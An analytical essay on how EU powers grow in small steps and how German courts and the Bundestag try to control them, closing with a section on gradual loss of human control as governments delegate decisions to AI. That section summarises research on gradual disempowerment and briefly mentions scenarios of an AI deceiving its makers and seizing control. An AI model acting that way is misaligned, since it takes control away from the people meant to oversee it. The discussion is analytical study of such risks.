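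Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta voted for the regulation but, according to Kreilinger, declared that it should not "constitute precedent" for getting around unanimity in foreign policy. Three days later, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, suggested using Article 122 again to lend Ukraine money raised from the assets. Governments chose a different loan.

Russia's central bank has challenged the regulation in the EU's General Court, arguing among other things that the Council evaded the unanimity rule. The case was still pending on 6 October 2026, when the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ reported that the court had allowed twelve member states, including Germany, to intervene in support of the Council (*Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ России*, 2026).

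### What the German Act leaves out

Sections 2 to 8 of the Act do not mention Article 122 or Article 114. Huber's *Die parlamentarische Kontrolle der supranationalen Herrschaftsgewalt* does not list Article 122 among the clauses that give national parliaments a ratification vote or a veto. The result is hard to defend, because Germany's parliament had to pass a statute before Germany could agree to extend a €6 million programme against euro counterfeiting, but did not have to pass one for €150 billion in defence loans.

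Emergency measures also avoid some of the weaker controls. The subsidiarity objection and the subsidiarity lawsuit apply only to legislative acts, and measures under Article 122 do not legally count as legislation because the article prescribes no legislative procedure. The government must still inform the Bundestag, which can adopt an opinion on the proposal. A majority that disliked SAFE could therefore have pressured the minister beforehand.

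Since July 2024 the European Parliament has had a modest check of its own on the use of Article 122. Its rules of procedure provide for the Commission to explain any such use, for the legal affairs committee to examine the choice of that article, and for later reports on whether the measure is still necessary. Mańko points out that a breach of these rules would not invalidate a measure. The German Act contains no comparable procedure.

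Garben warns that limiting one form of integration may encourage the use of another. The Russian case supports this for avoiding vetoes in the Council, but there is no similar evidence that anyone chose Article 122 to avoid a vote in the Bundestag. The incentive still exists, because the flexibility clause requires unanimity, the European Parliament's consent and a German statute, and a measure that fits under Article 122 needs none of these.

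### Why the steps add up

Political scientists have several explanations for why integration tends to accumulate. One is functional spillover, which Ernst Haas described in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958). States integrate one sector, find that it works badly while neighbouring sectors remain national, and integrate those as well. For example, states that create a common market in medical services soon have to decide who pays when a patient has an operation abroad. Citi documents a later case, in which the EU used its power over civilian research to move into defence research, an area national governments had long controlled alone.

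Spillover explains the pressure for a further step, but not why governments that value their powers give in to it. Paul Pierson argued in *The Path to European Integration* (1996) that governments create European institutions for their own purposes but then lose some of their control. Ministers think about the next election and give little weight to effects fifteen years away. They cannot foresee how policies will interact. The institutions acquire interests of their own, and a new government inherits commitments that it would never have made.

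Closing such a gap is harder than preventing it. A treaty change needs every member state's consent, so a single state that benefits from the gap can block it. Citizens and companies have also adapted to the existing rules, which makes reversing them expensive.

The Russian assets show how quickly this can happen. Under a regulation of 24 February 2026, Ukraine has to repay its EU loan only after it receives reparations from Russia, and the EU reserves the right to use the frozen assets to service the debt in the meantime, as Politis' *Russia's Central Bank Files Second Challenge at EU Court Over Frozen Assets* reports. So ten weeks after the freeze moved to its new legal basis, releasing the assets meant giving up security for a €90 billion loan.

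National governments often take part willingly. Garben describes how ministers can agree to an unpopular reform at European level and then present it at home as an obligation, much as in Gauweiler's story of the light bulb. Creep helps them do this because voters find it hard to tell who made the decision.

None of these mechanisms makes growth inevitable. Governments have kept their veto over taxation for decades, even though a single market creates pressure for common tax rules, and Haas himself had lost confidence in the theory by the mid-1970s. The mechanisms help explain why expansion is difficult to undo, but they are much less useful for predicting where it will happen next.

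### The case that creep is overstated

In a speech in October 2022, Koen Lenaerts, president of the Court of Justice, called it a myth that the Court lets the EU creep into national powers. He cited judgments in which the Court took the limits seriously, and the first tobacco ruling is a good example. Vėlyvytė replies that reviewing EU legislation is only part of the Court's work, and finds creep in how the Court applies free movement rules to national health care, education and labour law. The reply is persuasive for those three fields, but they are a selection of sensitive cases and cannot show how common the problem is across EU law.

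Defenders of the EU can also point out that elected governments voted for most of the measures critics complain about. Every government agreed to each use of the old flexibility clause. Laws under Article 114 need the support of a large majority of governments and the approval of the European Parliament, and national parliaments see the drafts in advance. Garben, though critical of creep in general, considers creep through legislation the least worrying form for that reason. If judges have already struck down national rules as obstacles to trade, EU legislation may even restore some democratic control over the subject.

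This argument is much weaker for Article 122, where the European Parliament has no vote, and it does not apply to judgments at all. It also relies on the consent of governments, which the German court had held could not replace parliament's consent. But the German government supported both SAFE and the asset freeze, and there is little sign that a majority in the Bundestag wanted it to do otherwise. An approval vote would probably have affected the record of who was responsible more than the outcome.

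Britain's Balance of Competences review was the most systematic attempt to test the complaint, and it was run by a government with reason to take the complaint seriously. Between 2012 and 2014, the review collected evidence from businesses, public bodies, academics and campaigners and published it in 32 reports. Some contributors objected to broad readings of the internal market power and the flexibility clause. But many thought the existing division of powers was roughly right, and overall the reports made no case for taking powers back on a large scale.

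That is good evidence against the claim that the EU had taken over national policy wholesale. It is weaker evidence on the German question, because the review mainly examined whether EU action served British interests, and people can be content with a power that their parliament never knowingly gave away. The review also ended before the recovery fund, the defence loans and the Russian asset freeze, so it could not assess the route that has grown most since.

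## Can courts and a duty to monitor catch what no vote covers?

German law has two further safeguards against growth in EU power that never comes to a vote in the Bundestag. The Federal Constitutional Court can examine an EU act and refuse to let it apply in Germany. The government and the Bundestag must also monitor how the EU institutions use their powers, and respond if the institutions exceed them.

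The Bundesverfassungsgericht reserved two kinds of review for itself in the Lisbon judgment. In ultra vires review, it checks whether an EU act stays within the powers the member states have conferred. In identity review, it checks whether the act respects the core of the constitution, which the eternity clause protects. The member states can cure an ultra vires act by amending the treaties to add the missing power, but no treaty amendment can cure a breach of constitutional identity.

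A vote in the Bundestag cures neither. The Federal Constitutional Court (2021) held in a case about a trade agreement that parliament may not authorise the government to agree to an EU act that exceeds the treaties. This weakens the advantage Kämmerer saw in express approval. Such approval may make the judges more reluctant to intervene, but it does not give the EU the power it lacks.

### Honeywell: only serious breaches count

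The first test after Lisbon came from an employment dispute. Honeywell had hired a worker on a fixed-term contract under a German statute that allowed such contracts, without any special reason, for anyone aged 52 or over. But in *Mangold* (2005), the Court of Justice had held that this rule breached a general EU principle against age discrimination, even though Germany's deadline for implementing the relevant directive had not yet passed. The German labour courts followed *Mangold* and ruled against Honeywell, which then complained that the Court of Justice had invented the principle and exceeded its powers.

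On 6 July 2010 the German judges dismissed the complaint without deciding whether *Mangold* was right. They held that a mistaken EU judgment is ultra vires only if it manifestly exceeds the EU's powers and shifts powers from the member states to the EU in a structurally significant way. The German court must also let the Court of Justice rule on the act first and allow it some margin for error. Judge Herbert Landau dissented, arguing that the Lisbon judgment had not required a structural shift.

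This test suits a single dramatic overreach better than gradual growth. A small extension of EU power is unlikely to be structurally significant by itself. It is also unlikely to be manifest, because its defenders can usually point to a slightly smaller extension that nobody stopped. The age discrimination cases show this pattern on a small scale. In January 2010, while Honeywell's complaint was pending, the Court of Justice relied on the same unwritten principle to set aside another German rule, on notice periods.

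There is still a good reason for the high threshold. If every national court could ignore any EU judgment it thought wrong, a company trading in several countries could face a different version of the same EU rule in each. The high threshold avoids this, but it also means the court overlooks most small steps.

### A vote for every large commitment

The euro crisis raised a more concrete question, because the rescue measures involved specific sums of money. In 2010 Germany authorised guarantees of up to €22.4 billion for loans to Greece and up to €147.6 billion for a temporary rescue fund. Gauweiler and a group of economists complained that the Bundestag was losing control of the budget.

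On 7 September 2011 the court upheld the guarantees but interpreted the statute on the rescue fund as requiring the government to obtain the consent of the Bundestag's budget committee before giving a guarantee. The statute's wording required the government only to seek agreement with the committee first. The court had made much the same correction in the Lisbon judgment.

The Bundestag then tried to hand urgent and confidential decisions about the fund to a panel of nine members. Two Social Democratic members sued, and on 28 February 2012 they mostly won. The judges held that the budget is a matter for all members. They let the panel keep only decisions on buying bonds in the market, because publicity could defeat the purpose of those purchases. The duty thus protected members against their own majority as well as against the EU.

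The permanent fund, the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), was larger still. Germany's share was €21.7 billion in paid-in capital and €168.3 billion that the fund could call on later. According to Huber, about 47,000 citizens joined the complaints against the fund. In September 2012 the judges let Germany ratify the ESM treaty on two conditions. Germany's liability could not rise above its €190 billion share unless Germany's representative agreed, and the fund's secrecy rules could not keep information from the Bundestag and the Bundesrat. The euro states confirmed both points in a joint declaration two weeks later.

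The final ESM ruling of March 2014 set out the principle behind these decisions. The Bundestag must approve every large aid measure individually and keep enough influence over how the fund spends the money. The greater the financial commitment, the stronger its rights of approval and control must be. The Bundestag must also always budget for likely capital calls, because a state that pays late loses its votes in the fund, and Germany could lose its veto that way.

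These rulings successfully extended the approval duty because a guarantee has a date, an amount and a German signature, so Parliament knows when to vote and on what.

### OMT: a duty to keep watching

The next case began in September 2012, when the European Central Bank (ECB) announced Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT). The ECB promised to buy bonds of struggling euro states, with no upper limit set in advance, if those states accepted reform conditions. Critics said that this was economic policy, which belongs to the member states, and that it indirectly financed governments. The announcement calmed the markets, and the ECB never bought a bond under the programme.

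The ECB is independent and may not take instructions from governments, so no German representative could wait for a statute before voting, as a minister does under the Responsibility for Integration Act. In January 2014 the German court asked the Court of Justice for a ruling for the first time. The Court of Justice upheld the bond-buying programme in June 2015 but set limits on it. On 21 June 2016 the German judges accepted this answer on the understanding that the ECB would, among other things, fix the volume of purchases beforehand and buy only the bonds of states that could still borrow in the market.

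The OMT ruling also gave the government and the Bundestag a duty to monitor continuously whether EU institutions keep to the integration programme. Huber explains that they must also track the volume and risk of the bonds the ECB holds, since losses could affect the federal budget. If the government lacks the information, it must obtain it, for instance from the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, which has a legal duty to advise it.

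If the EU commits a manifest and structurally significant breach of its powers, the German government and the Bundestag must decide how to respond. They can seek a treaty change that gives the EU the missing power. Otherwise they must work for the repeal of the EU act and limit its effects in Germany in the meantime. Their means range from a parliamentary question to a lawsuit at the Court of Justice or, in theory, a vote of no confidence in the chancellor. Once the Federal Constitutional Court has found a breach, the full Bundestag must debate the response in public, and a closed committee meeting is not enough.

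Parliament's inaction blocks a step under the approval duty, but under the monitoring duty the EU act stays in force and someone has to go to court to show that parliament should have acted. Huber found it hard to judge whether the Bundestag was meeting its responsibility towards the ECB. The only sign of activity he cited was a visit by ECB president Mario Draghi in September 2016.

He also doubted that the Bundestag could monitor the EU as a whole. It would have to screen all proposed EU laws, match its committees to the formations in which ministers meet in the Council, and hire many more staff. Even then, it would miss much that matters, because ECB programmes and Court of Justice rulings are not legislative proposals.

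### PSPP: the breach and what came of it

In March 2015 the ECB began buying government bonds on a large scale to push inflation up towards 2%. By November 2019 it held about €2.1 trillion under this Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP). Gauweiler filed another complaint, as did Bernd Lucke, an economist who had co-founded the party Alternative for Germany and later left it. The German court again asked the Court of Justice for a ruling, and in December 2018 the Court of Justice upheld the programme.

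On 5 May 2020, the German judges rejected that answer by seven votes to one. They objected that the ECB had not shown how it weighed the programme's monetary purpose against its side effects on savers, house prices, banks and public debt. In their view, the Court of Justice had let the ECB avoid this weighing, and they called its judgment incomprehensible. They declared both the judgment and the ECB's decisions ultra vires, the German court's first such finding. They did not find that the ECB was illegally financing governments.

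The judges held that the government and the Bundestag had breached their monitoring duty, and so violated the complainants' right to vote, by failing to press the ECB for a proper assessment. If the ECB did not supply one within three months, the Bundesbank would have to stop taking part in the purchases.

The ECB's governing council discussed the programme's side effects at its June 2020 meeting, published an account of the discussion, and let the Bundesbank pass internal papers to Berlin. On 2 July the Bundestag adopted a motion from the Free Democrats, the Greens and the two governing groups that accepted the ECB's explanation as sufficient. The finance ministry agreed, and the Bundesbank kept buying bonds after the deadline. Some complainants asked the court to enforce its judgment, but in April 2021 it refused, partly because the government and the Bundestag had taken action and had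 wide discretion over how to respond.

The European Commission opened infringement proceedings against Germany in June 2021. It argued that the German court had violated the primacy of EU law, the rule that EU law prevails over conflicting national law, and had set a dangerous precedent for other countries. It closed the case on 2 December 2021 after the German government formally recognised the primacy of EU law and the final authority of the Court of Justice. The government also promised to use every means available to avoid another ultra vires finding.

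That promise could not bind the judges, who are independent of the government. But it gives ministers a further reason to fulfil the monitoring duty and to press EU institutions for convincing reasons before a dispute reaches court. Because of the settlement, the Court of Justice never ruled on whether Germany had broken EU law.

The most famous use of the duty thus changed no bond purchase, but it led to a written justification, an open debate in the Bundestag, and wider disclosure of ECB papers to its members than before. The ECB's new strategy of July 2021 committed it to considering proportionality and side effects in its decisions. The German ruling probably contributed to this, though the ECB also had its own reasons to review its strategy after years of unusual policy.

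### CETA: committees that can change a treaty

In the dispute over CETA, the trade agreement with Canada, the court intervened before provisional application began. CETA's joint committees could alter parts of the agreement itself, which raised the same problem as a passerelle clause.

On 13 October 2016 the judges declined to stop provisional application but set conditions. Governments had to leave out subjects the EU might lack the power to cover, ensure democratic control over committee decisions, and preserve Germany's ability to end provisional application on its own. The Council then excluded investment protection, among other subjects. The EU and its members also recorded that they would decide by common accord what position to take on any committee decision affecting national powers.

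The Left Party's parliamentary group argued that the Bundestag should have given the German minister a mandate by statute instead of merely adopting a statement of position. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected the group's application as inadmissible on 2 March 2021. It also explained that a court may find parliament in breach of its responsibility only if parliament takes no action at all, if its measures are evidently unsuitable or completely inadequate, or if they fall far short of the aim.

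The Bundestag passed that test easily. It had debated CETA in several plenary sessions, heard experts, and involved a lead committee and ten others. The judges also found that the Bundestag's motion of September 2016 gave the government clear instructions. One of the judges, Peter Huber, had complained in his article four years earlier that the same motion left the government's instructions unclear.

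The two assessments are compatible because Huber's article was about what a responsible parliament should do, while the ruling was about the minimum that a court can enforce. But that minimum is much lower, so a parliament that holds many debates and misses the central risk meets it without meeting Huber's standard.

### EU borrowing and a friendlier court

The EU's pandemic recovery fund reached the court in 2021, when more than 2,000 citizens supported a complaint against the German approval statute. The judges first stopped the Federal President from signing the statute, then allowed him to sign three weeks later. They gave their final ruling on 6 December 2022.

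The judges accepted that the EU may borrow, but only if the revenue decision provides for the loans, the money serves tasks for which the EU has a specific power, and the borrowing is limited in time and amount. The total of such other revenue also may not exceed the EU's own resources, the regular income it receives mainly through its members. The judges doubted whether all of the fund's spending, including its large share for climate and digital projects, was really a response to the pandemic. But they found no manifest breach and upheld the statute. They also told the government and the Bundestag to keep reviewing how the EU used the money and what risk this created for the German budget.

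*Breaking with Lisbon* (Knecht 2025) treats this ruling as part of a retreat from the strictness of PSPP. Peter Müller, the one dissenting judge, thought his colleagues were withdrawing from ultra vires review altogether. The majority had serious doubts but chose not to consult the Court of Justice. The ruling shows a weakness in a test that looks for manifest breaches, because the more complicated the legal construction behind a new EU activity, the easier it is to call the matter arguable.

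In February 2024 the court went further and used the duty to support an EU rule rather than to limit the EU's powers. An EU electoral act required large member states to exclude parties with less than 2% of the vote from the European Parliament. The satirical party Die Partei objected, citing decisions of 2011 and 2014 in which the court had struck down German thresholds. The court rejected the challenge, writing that Germany shares responsibility for keeping the European Parliament able to function, partly because of its responsibility for integration.

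Knecht says this was the first time the panel that handles most EU cases had used the concept to support an EU institution. Scholars had long argued that it should support EU action as well as restrain it. If the judges develop the idea, a government that wants to agree to more EU action could cite the same duty that once required it to hesitate. Knecht is cautious because the complaint was easy to reject and the court's reasoning may not carry over to harder cases. Changes among the judges may also explain the new tone, and later appointments could reverse it.

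The trend continued in a church employment case. Vera Egenberger, who belonged to no church, applied to a Protestant welfare organisation for a job that involved writing a report on eliminating discrimination (EU Law Analysis, 2025), but she was not interviewed. In 2018 the Court of Justice interpreted EU discrimination law as limiting churches' freedom to require membership, and Germany's highest labour court awarded her compensation. The employer asked the Federal Constitutional Court to disregard the EU judgment as ultra vires.

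The court's order of 29 September 2025 favoured the employer but accepted the EU judgment as binding and found no ultra vires act. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Der Egenberger-Beschluss des BVerfG vom 29. September 2025* (2025), the employer won because the labour court had given the employer's religious freedom too little weight. The judges made the permissible membership requirement depend on the job, with the requirement carrying more weight the more the post matters to a church's religious identity.

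Lawyers disagree about what this restraint means. Verfassungsblog's *Kurswechsel im Europaverfassungsrecht* (2025) welcomed the decision as part of a consistent turn towards EU law. In Verfassungsblog's *No Elegy for Ultra Vires* (2026), Benedikt Riedl replies that the lack of open conflict does not settle who enforces the limits of EU power. He thinks the judges still exercised review, because they examined the EU judgment's reasoning seriously and found it tenable. The decision supports that reading, but a single case in which the court accepted an EU judgment does not show how it would treat one it found untenable.

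### When does review change anything?

The court achieved the most when it ruled before Germany had given its agreement. The other governments needed Germany's consent to the ESM treaty and CETA's provisional application, so they had good reason to meet the judges' conditions. The PSPP ruling came five years after the first purchases and mainly produced an explanation of what the ECB was already doing. In *Honeywell*, the contested EU judgment was almost five years old, and the complainant obtained nothing.

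Timing alone is not enough, since Germany had not yet approved the recovery fund either, and the judges still asked the other governments for nothing. But timing usually matters more than how harshly a judgment is worded. The PSPP judgment was far harsher than the ESM ruling and secured less. This is a problem for the monitoring duty, which applies mainly to powers that Germany has already transferred.

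Riedl thinks court review has a preventive effect that a list of outcomes would miss. In 1974 the German court reserved the right to test European law against German fundamental rights for as long as European protection was inadequate. The Court of Justice then took fundamental rights more seriously. Riedl believes that ultra vires review now puts similar pressure on the Court of Justice to respect the limits of EU competence. This is plausible, because lawyers for the EU institutions read German judgments. But those lawyers can also learn how to justify a measure without narrowing it, as they did after the first tobacco ruling.

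### Does any test add up the steps?

Most of these tests examine one act at a time. The following comparison shows where earlier steps can count.

| Test | What the judges examine | Do earlier steps count? |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra vires review | Whether one EU act manifestly exceeds the treaties | Not as a total |
| Identity review | Whether an act or treaty damages the constitution's core | Indirectly, if the latest step leaves the Bundestag with too little to decide |
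| Budget test from the euro rescue cases | Whether financial commitments deprive the Bundestag of control over the budget | Yes |
| Borrowing limit of 2022 | Whether borrowed and other revenue exceeds the EU's own resources | Yes, for money only |
| Paragraph 264 of the Lisbon judgment | Whether EU power has outgrown its democratic legitimation | Yes, for all EU powers |

The budget test comes closest to a working cumulative test. Under the ESM ruling, which Huber quotes, the Bundestag may not submit to financial mechanisms that could create incalculable burdens without its prior consent. The judges expressly included burdens that become visible only when the individual measures are considered together. Ten guarantees of €20 billion could therefore raise a problem that none of them raises alone.

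Even here the court set no figure and left the Bundestag to decide what total was responsible. It would intervene only if the commitments effectively ended the Bundestag's control of the budget for a considerable time. The borrowing rule of 2022 has a clearer limit because it compares two sums of money. The recovery fund's €750 billion stayed below the EU's regular seven-year budget of about €1,074 billion in the same prices. But a rule about revenue does not measure how much power the EU gains. For example, the member states lost a veto when the EU froze Russia's central bank assets, which required no EU borrowing.

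Paragraph 264 of the Lisbon judgment covers everything the EU does. There the Bundesverfassungsgericht said that if the EU's powers and political independence reached the level of the federal government in a federal state, the result would be a democratic deficit that the Basic Law does not permit. It also said that if a mismatch arises during integration between the powers the EU exercises and its democratic legitimation, Germany must work for change and, in an extreme case, refuse to take part in the EU any further.

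Because the test refers to powers that the EU "exercised", and not only to those parliament transferred on paper, it can cover heavy use of old powers, such as the emergency measures under Article 122. It also does not require an unlawful act, so in principle a long series of lawful and individually harmless steps could trigger it.

No German court appears to have found such a mismatch. One obstacle is that there is no unit for measuring public power. Counting legal acts would give a directive on battery labels the same weight as a ruling on the right to strike, which affects how workers can bargain for their pay. Under the Lisbon judgment, a state need not keep a predetermined amount or set of powers, but it must keep sufficient room to shape sensitive areas, including criminal law, the use of force, the budget, social policy and education. This helps judges recognise a serious loss of power,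 but not the point at which many small losses add up to one.

Huber concedes that this is difficult to apply in individual cases, but insists that nobody can seriously deny that democracy in a nation state depends on a parliament with substantial tasks. He is right about the principle, but it only settles extreme cases, such as a parliament left with nothing to decide, which would plainly fail the test. The usual dispute is about a parliament that still decides a great deal, but somewhat less than before.

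Legitimation is just as hard to weigh, and the court's view of it has changed. In 2009 the judges treated national parliaments as its main source, with the European Parliament in a supporting role. Knecht argues that the 2024 ruling accepted the treaty's model, in which the European Parliament represents EU citizens in its own right. If he is correct, the same amount of EU power now looks better legitimated than before, though the institutions are the same.

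Court procedure also makes it hard to challenge powers that expand gradually. A constitutional complaint against a statute must normally reach the court within a year, and a dispute between state organs within six months. These deadlines suit challenges to a recent act, but a gradual expansion has no single date from which to count. Complainants can challenge a continuing failure to act, as they did over the ECB, but they still have to say what parliament should have noticed and when.

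The remedies do not fit gradual change either. Germany needs the consent of every other member state to reduce the EU's powers by treaty, and although it can leave the EU without anyone's consent, it would lose the single market by doing so. For many mismatches, unanimous consent is out of reach and leaving the EU would be absurd. As a practical improvement, Huber suggests writing rules on termination and withdrawal into future treaties linked to the EU, which would let a parliament leave one arrangement without having to threaten to leave all of them.

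### Who has the last word?

National review of EU acts conflicts with the position of the Court of Justice, which stated three days after the PSPP ruling that it alone can declare an act of an EU institution contrary to EU law. The main argument for this position is that EU law must apply uniformly. The ECB, for example, could not conduct one monetary policy for the whole euro area if its bond purchases were lawful in France but unlawful in Germany.

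Riedl answers that the EU has only the powers its members gave it, so its court cannot be the sole judge of how far those powers extend. He points out that other national courts make similar reservations. In *Ajos*, Denmark's Supreme Court refused to follow the Court of Justice on the same age discrimination principle that Honeywell had challenged. The Czech Constitutional Court rejected an EU judgment on pensions in 2012. Riedl also relies on the EU's treaty commitment to respect national constitutional identities.

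The examples show that the German reservation is not unusual, but they do not show that EU law permits it, because the promise to respect national identities is part of a treaty that the Court of Justice interprets. Each court starts from its own founding document, and no higher court can decide between them. That is one reason the Commission's case ended in a political declaration.

There is also a danger that a court under political control will imitate this kind of review. In October 2021 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, which the governing party had filled with its allies, declared central parts of the EU treaties incompatible with the Polish constitution. Riedl wants to prevent such abuse through a fixed procedure. A national court would have to distinguish an ordinary error from a real seizure of power, consult the Court of Justice, and examine whether that court's answer followed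 recognisable legal methods. It could not use the review to escape the EU's basic values. These steps would constrain a court acting in good faith, but a politically controlled court could claim to have followed them all.

In Germany, the more common complaint is that the judges patronise parliament. Critics say the Bundestag should decide whether and how to use its rights without a court pushing it. Norbert Lammert, then the Bundestag's president, publicly called for judicial restraint in 2017. Some lawyers add that the court's reading of Article 38 lets almost any voter challenge European policy, although the constitution reserves general complaints about legality for particular state bodies.

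Huber replies that the court reviews whether parliament decides, not how it decides. Voters can use Article 38 to stop their vote from losing its substance, but not to have judges check every policy. He also rejects a comparison with Westminster, because the British Parliament is itself sovereign, while the Bundestag is the agent of a sovereign people. It therefore may not simply give away the people's powers or decline to look after them. Because European decisions involve so many institutions, voters also need to see what their own representatives did.

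This defence fits the ESM rulings well. The judges insisted that the Bundestag vote on large commitments but left the amounts to its members. It fits PSPP less well, because the judges told the Bundestag which defect to pursue and what kind of explanation to seek. They returned to Huber's distinction in 2021, when they accepted the Bundestag's favourable view of the ECB's answer without asking whether the members had judged it well.

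Judge Michael Gerhardt had already attacked the distinction on different grounds in his 2014 dissent in the OMT case. He argued that a parliament that watches an EU institution and chooses not to intervene has also made a political decision, for which voters can punish it at the next election. This is persuasive when members have debated the matter but weaker when they have never considered it, and their inaction looks the same from outside in both cases.

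A court can enforce a duty to decide only if it can tell when a decision became necessary. When the government requests a new guarantee, the date of the request is enough. But when a power grows through many small uses, someone must first set the point at which parliament has to review the total, and neither the judges nor the Responsibility for Integration Act has done so.

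## Is authority passing to AI systems in steps that no one votes on?

Power can also shift in small steps inside a single government, when public bodies hand work to artificial intelligence (AI). An office that decides benefit claims might first use software to sort them, then to suggest decisions, and later to send out those decisions unless an official objects. This is AI delegation, which means letting an AI system make, or in practice settle, decisions that a public official used to make. None of these steps needs a treaty, and many need no new law.

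*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a long series of such adoptions, each sensible to the people who decide on it, could cause humans to lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state. This could happen without any AI system seeking power. It would be enough for machines to become cheaper and better than people at most tasks, and for those who keep relying on people to fall behind. Earlier writing on extreme risks from AI mostly described a sudden event, such as a powerful system deceiving its makers and seizing control.

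### Why a state might stop needing its citizens

Citizens influence a democratic state openly through elections. Kulveit and colleagues think citizens may have even more influence because the state cannot run without them. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no state has ever been able to do without its people.

Taxes are the most familiar example. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing wages has good reason to fund schools and keep people productive. If AI systems did most of the work, more revenue would come from AI profits, and the government would have less reason to invest in its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to oil states, where citizens pay little tax and take less part in politics.

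Governments also need police officers and soldiers, who come from the population and can refuse an order. Automated surveillance and weapons would leave fewer people who could refuse. Officials and judges apply rules with some discretion, and can often find a way around a rule when they see that it produces an absurd result. If AI systems apply the rules, and later help to draft and interpret them, citizens lose that flexibility and may struggle to understand the law without an AI system of their own.

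Governments have ordinary reasons for adopting AI, and a minister could defend any of them in parliament. Rival states are adopting it, software costs less than staff and works at night, and it doesn't take bribes or build up a power base of its own.

In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, crime falls, services improve and elections continue. But politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law means. Oversight boards still meet, though they may need more AI to check the first systems' work. In the extreme outcome, the state no longer depends on people and has little reason to look after them.

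The argument about administration is the most convincing, because it depends only on the kind of AI adoption already under way. The argument about taxes depends on AI taking over most paid work, which is still a forecast. The comparison with oil states is also weaker than it looks, because Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one. A government's source of income therefore does not by itself determine how it treats its citizens.

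### Would people notice and resist?

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, extends the argument about formal power to a scenario set around 2049, when AI systems match or exceed people at most intellectual work. Governments attend to visible crises and neglect slow problems. Experts in long-term planning leave or move to emergency work, so officials become less able to question what the systems recommend. The systems also keep pursuing the values their designers gave them, even after the public's values have changed. People still vote and representatives still pass budgets, but the representatives only approve recommendations whose origins they cannot trace.

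In Sahoo's simulation of this process, human capacity to contest decisions fell beyond recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as registers for challenging decisions. These figures are not a forecast, because they come from equations Sahoo chose and not from measurements of any real agency. The distinction between holding a power and using it is more useful. A legislature that approves a recommendation it cannot check still has its formal authority, so an observer who looks only at the rules would not see that it had stopped using that authority.

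Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out society's response. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, feedback only makes things worse. For example, growing corporate power brings political influence, which brings more corporate power. Jedlička argues that feedback also works in the other direction, because people form opinions about a technology, organise and resist. The examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who demanded protection against AI in their 2023 strike. Institutions also differ between countries. The EU has stronger labour and social protections than the United States and may cope better with the disruption, so Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would be as "global and permanent" as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

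This is a good objection to treating the end state as inevitable, but it is less reassuring about the early steps. Kulveit and colleagues consider that people might try to stop the process, but answer that firms profiting from AI would use their wealth to influence the state and public opinion. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Resistance also tends to form around a loss people can see, such as a job, so few will protest a change to a claims system's default setting.

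In 2015 the Australian government began using simple automated calculations, well short of modern AI, to claim back welfare payments under a scheme known as Robodebt. The scheme compared people's benefits with an average of their yearly income, which produced false debts for those whose earnings varied. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the method would need a change in the law, but parliament never voted on one. Campaigners and court cases ended the practice in 2019, and the government later agreed to refund about 470,000 debts. The correction took four years, and it happened because people received bills they knew to be wrong. Errors that people never see, such as software ranking a claim too low for anyone to read it, could last much longer.

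### What the American inventories record

The United States publishes a yearly list of how its federal agencies use AI. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) combines the agencies' own lists to produce it. The first Trump administration ordered agencies to compile these lists in 2020, and Congress later required them by law.

GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 3,611 AI uses across federal agencies for 2025, up 105% from 1,757 the year before. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the rise at 69%, which implies a larger 2024 total of about 2,100. The 2025 figure was five times that of 2023. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the lists for Brookings, told FedScoop that the increase reflected new uses, better reporting "and also NASA", whose list had grown unusually fast.

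Agencies had deployed or piloted only about half of these uses (1,818), according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Many support back-office work. Others come closer to decisions about people, such as the 17 Social Security Administration uses that support services and benefits processing and the 170 Justice Department uses that support law enforcement.

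OMB requires extra safeguards for high-impact AI, meaning systems whose output has a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system beforehand, assess and monitor its effects, train staff and offer a way to appeal. Agencies put 445 uses in this category in 2025, up from 351 in the equivalent category in 2024, but the share of all listed uses fell from 16.5% to 12.3%.

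The definition had changed in between. The Biden administration's rules covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, while the Trump administration's rules require the AI output to be the principal basis for it. Of the uses Brookings could match across both years, agencies moved 32 out of the stricter category and eight into it. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI output was not the principal basis for a decision. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. The 32 included systems that sort threats for FBI field offices.

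That reason may be correct for a system that only ranks threats. But an FBI office has limited staff, and if agents never reach the bottom of the list, the ranking in practice determines which threats they ignore. FedScoop reports that OMB told agencies to assess an AI system's output and risks regardless of whether a person oversees the decision. An agency can follow that instruction and still conclude that the output was only one factor among several.

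The count of 445 also excludes 110 systems that agencies decided were not high-impact, although they belong to a category presumed to be, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), a private reconstruction of OMB's data. Including them would raise the count by about a quarter.

### Waivers and relabelling

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the system. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* covers 28 agencies that its reporters contacted. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required information for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrew four others. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended any use that did not comply. Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had neither posted updated lists nor answered the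 reporters.

In the 2025 lists, published before FedScoop's survey, more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. The safeguards themselves may have been in place, but outsiders had no way to tell.

An agency may waive a safeguard that would seriously obstruct critical work, but it must report the waiver to OMB and the public. FedScoop found hardly any waivers. The Energy Department used one for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it did not class the tool as high-impact. The department also reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses, one of them involving Microsoft's Copilot assistant, as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system.

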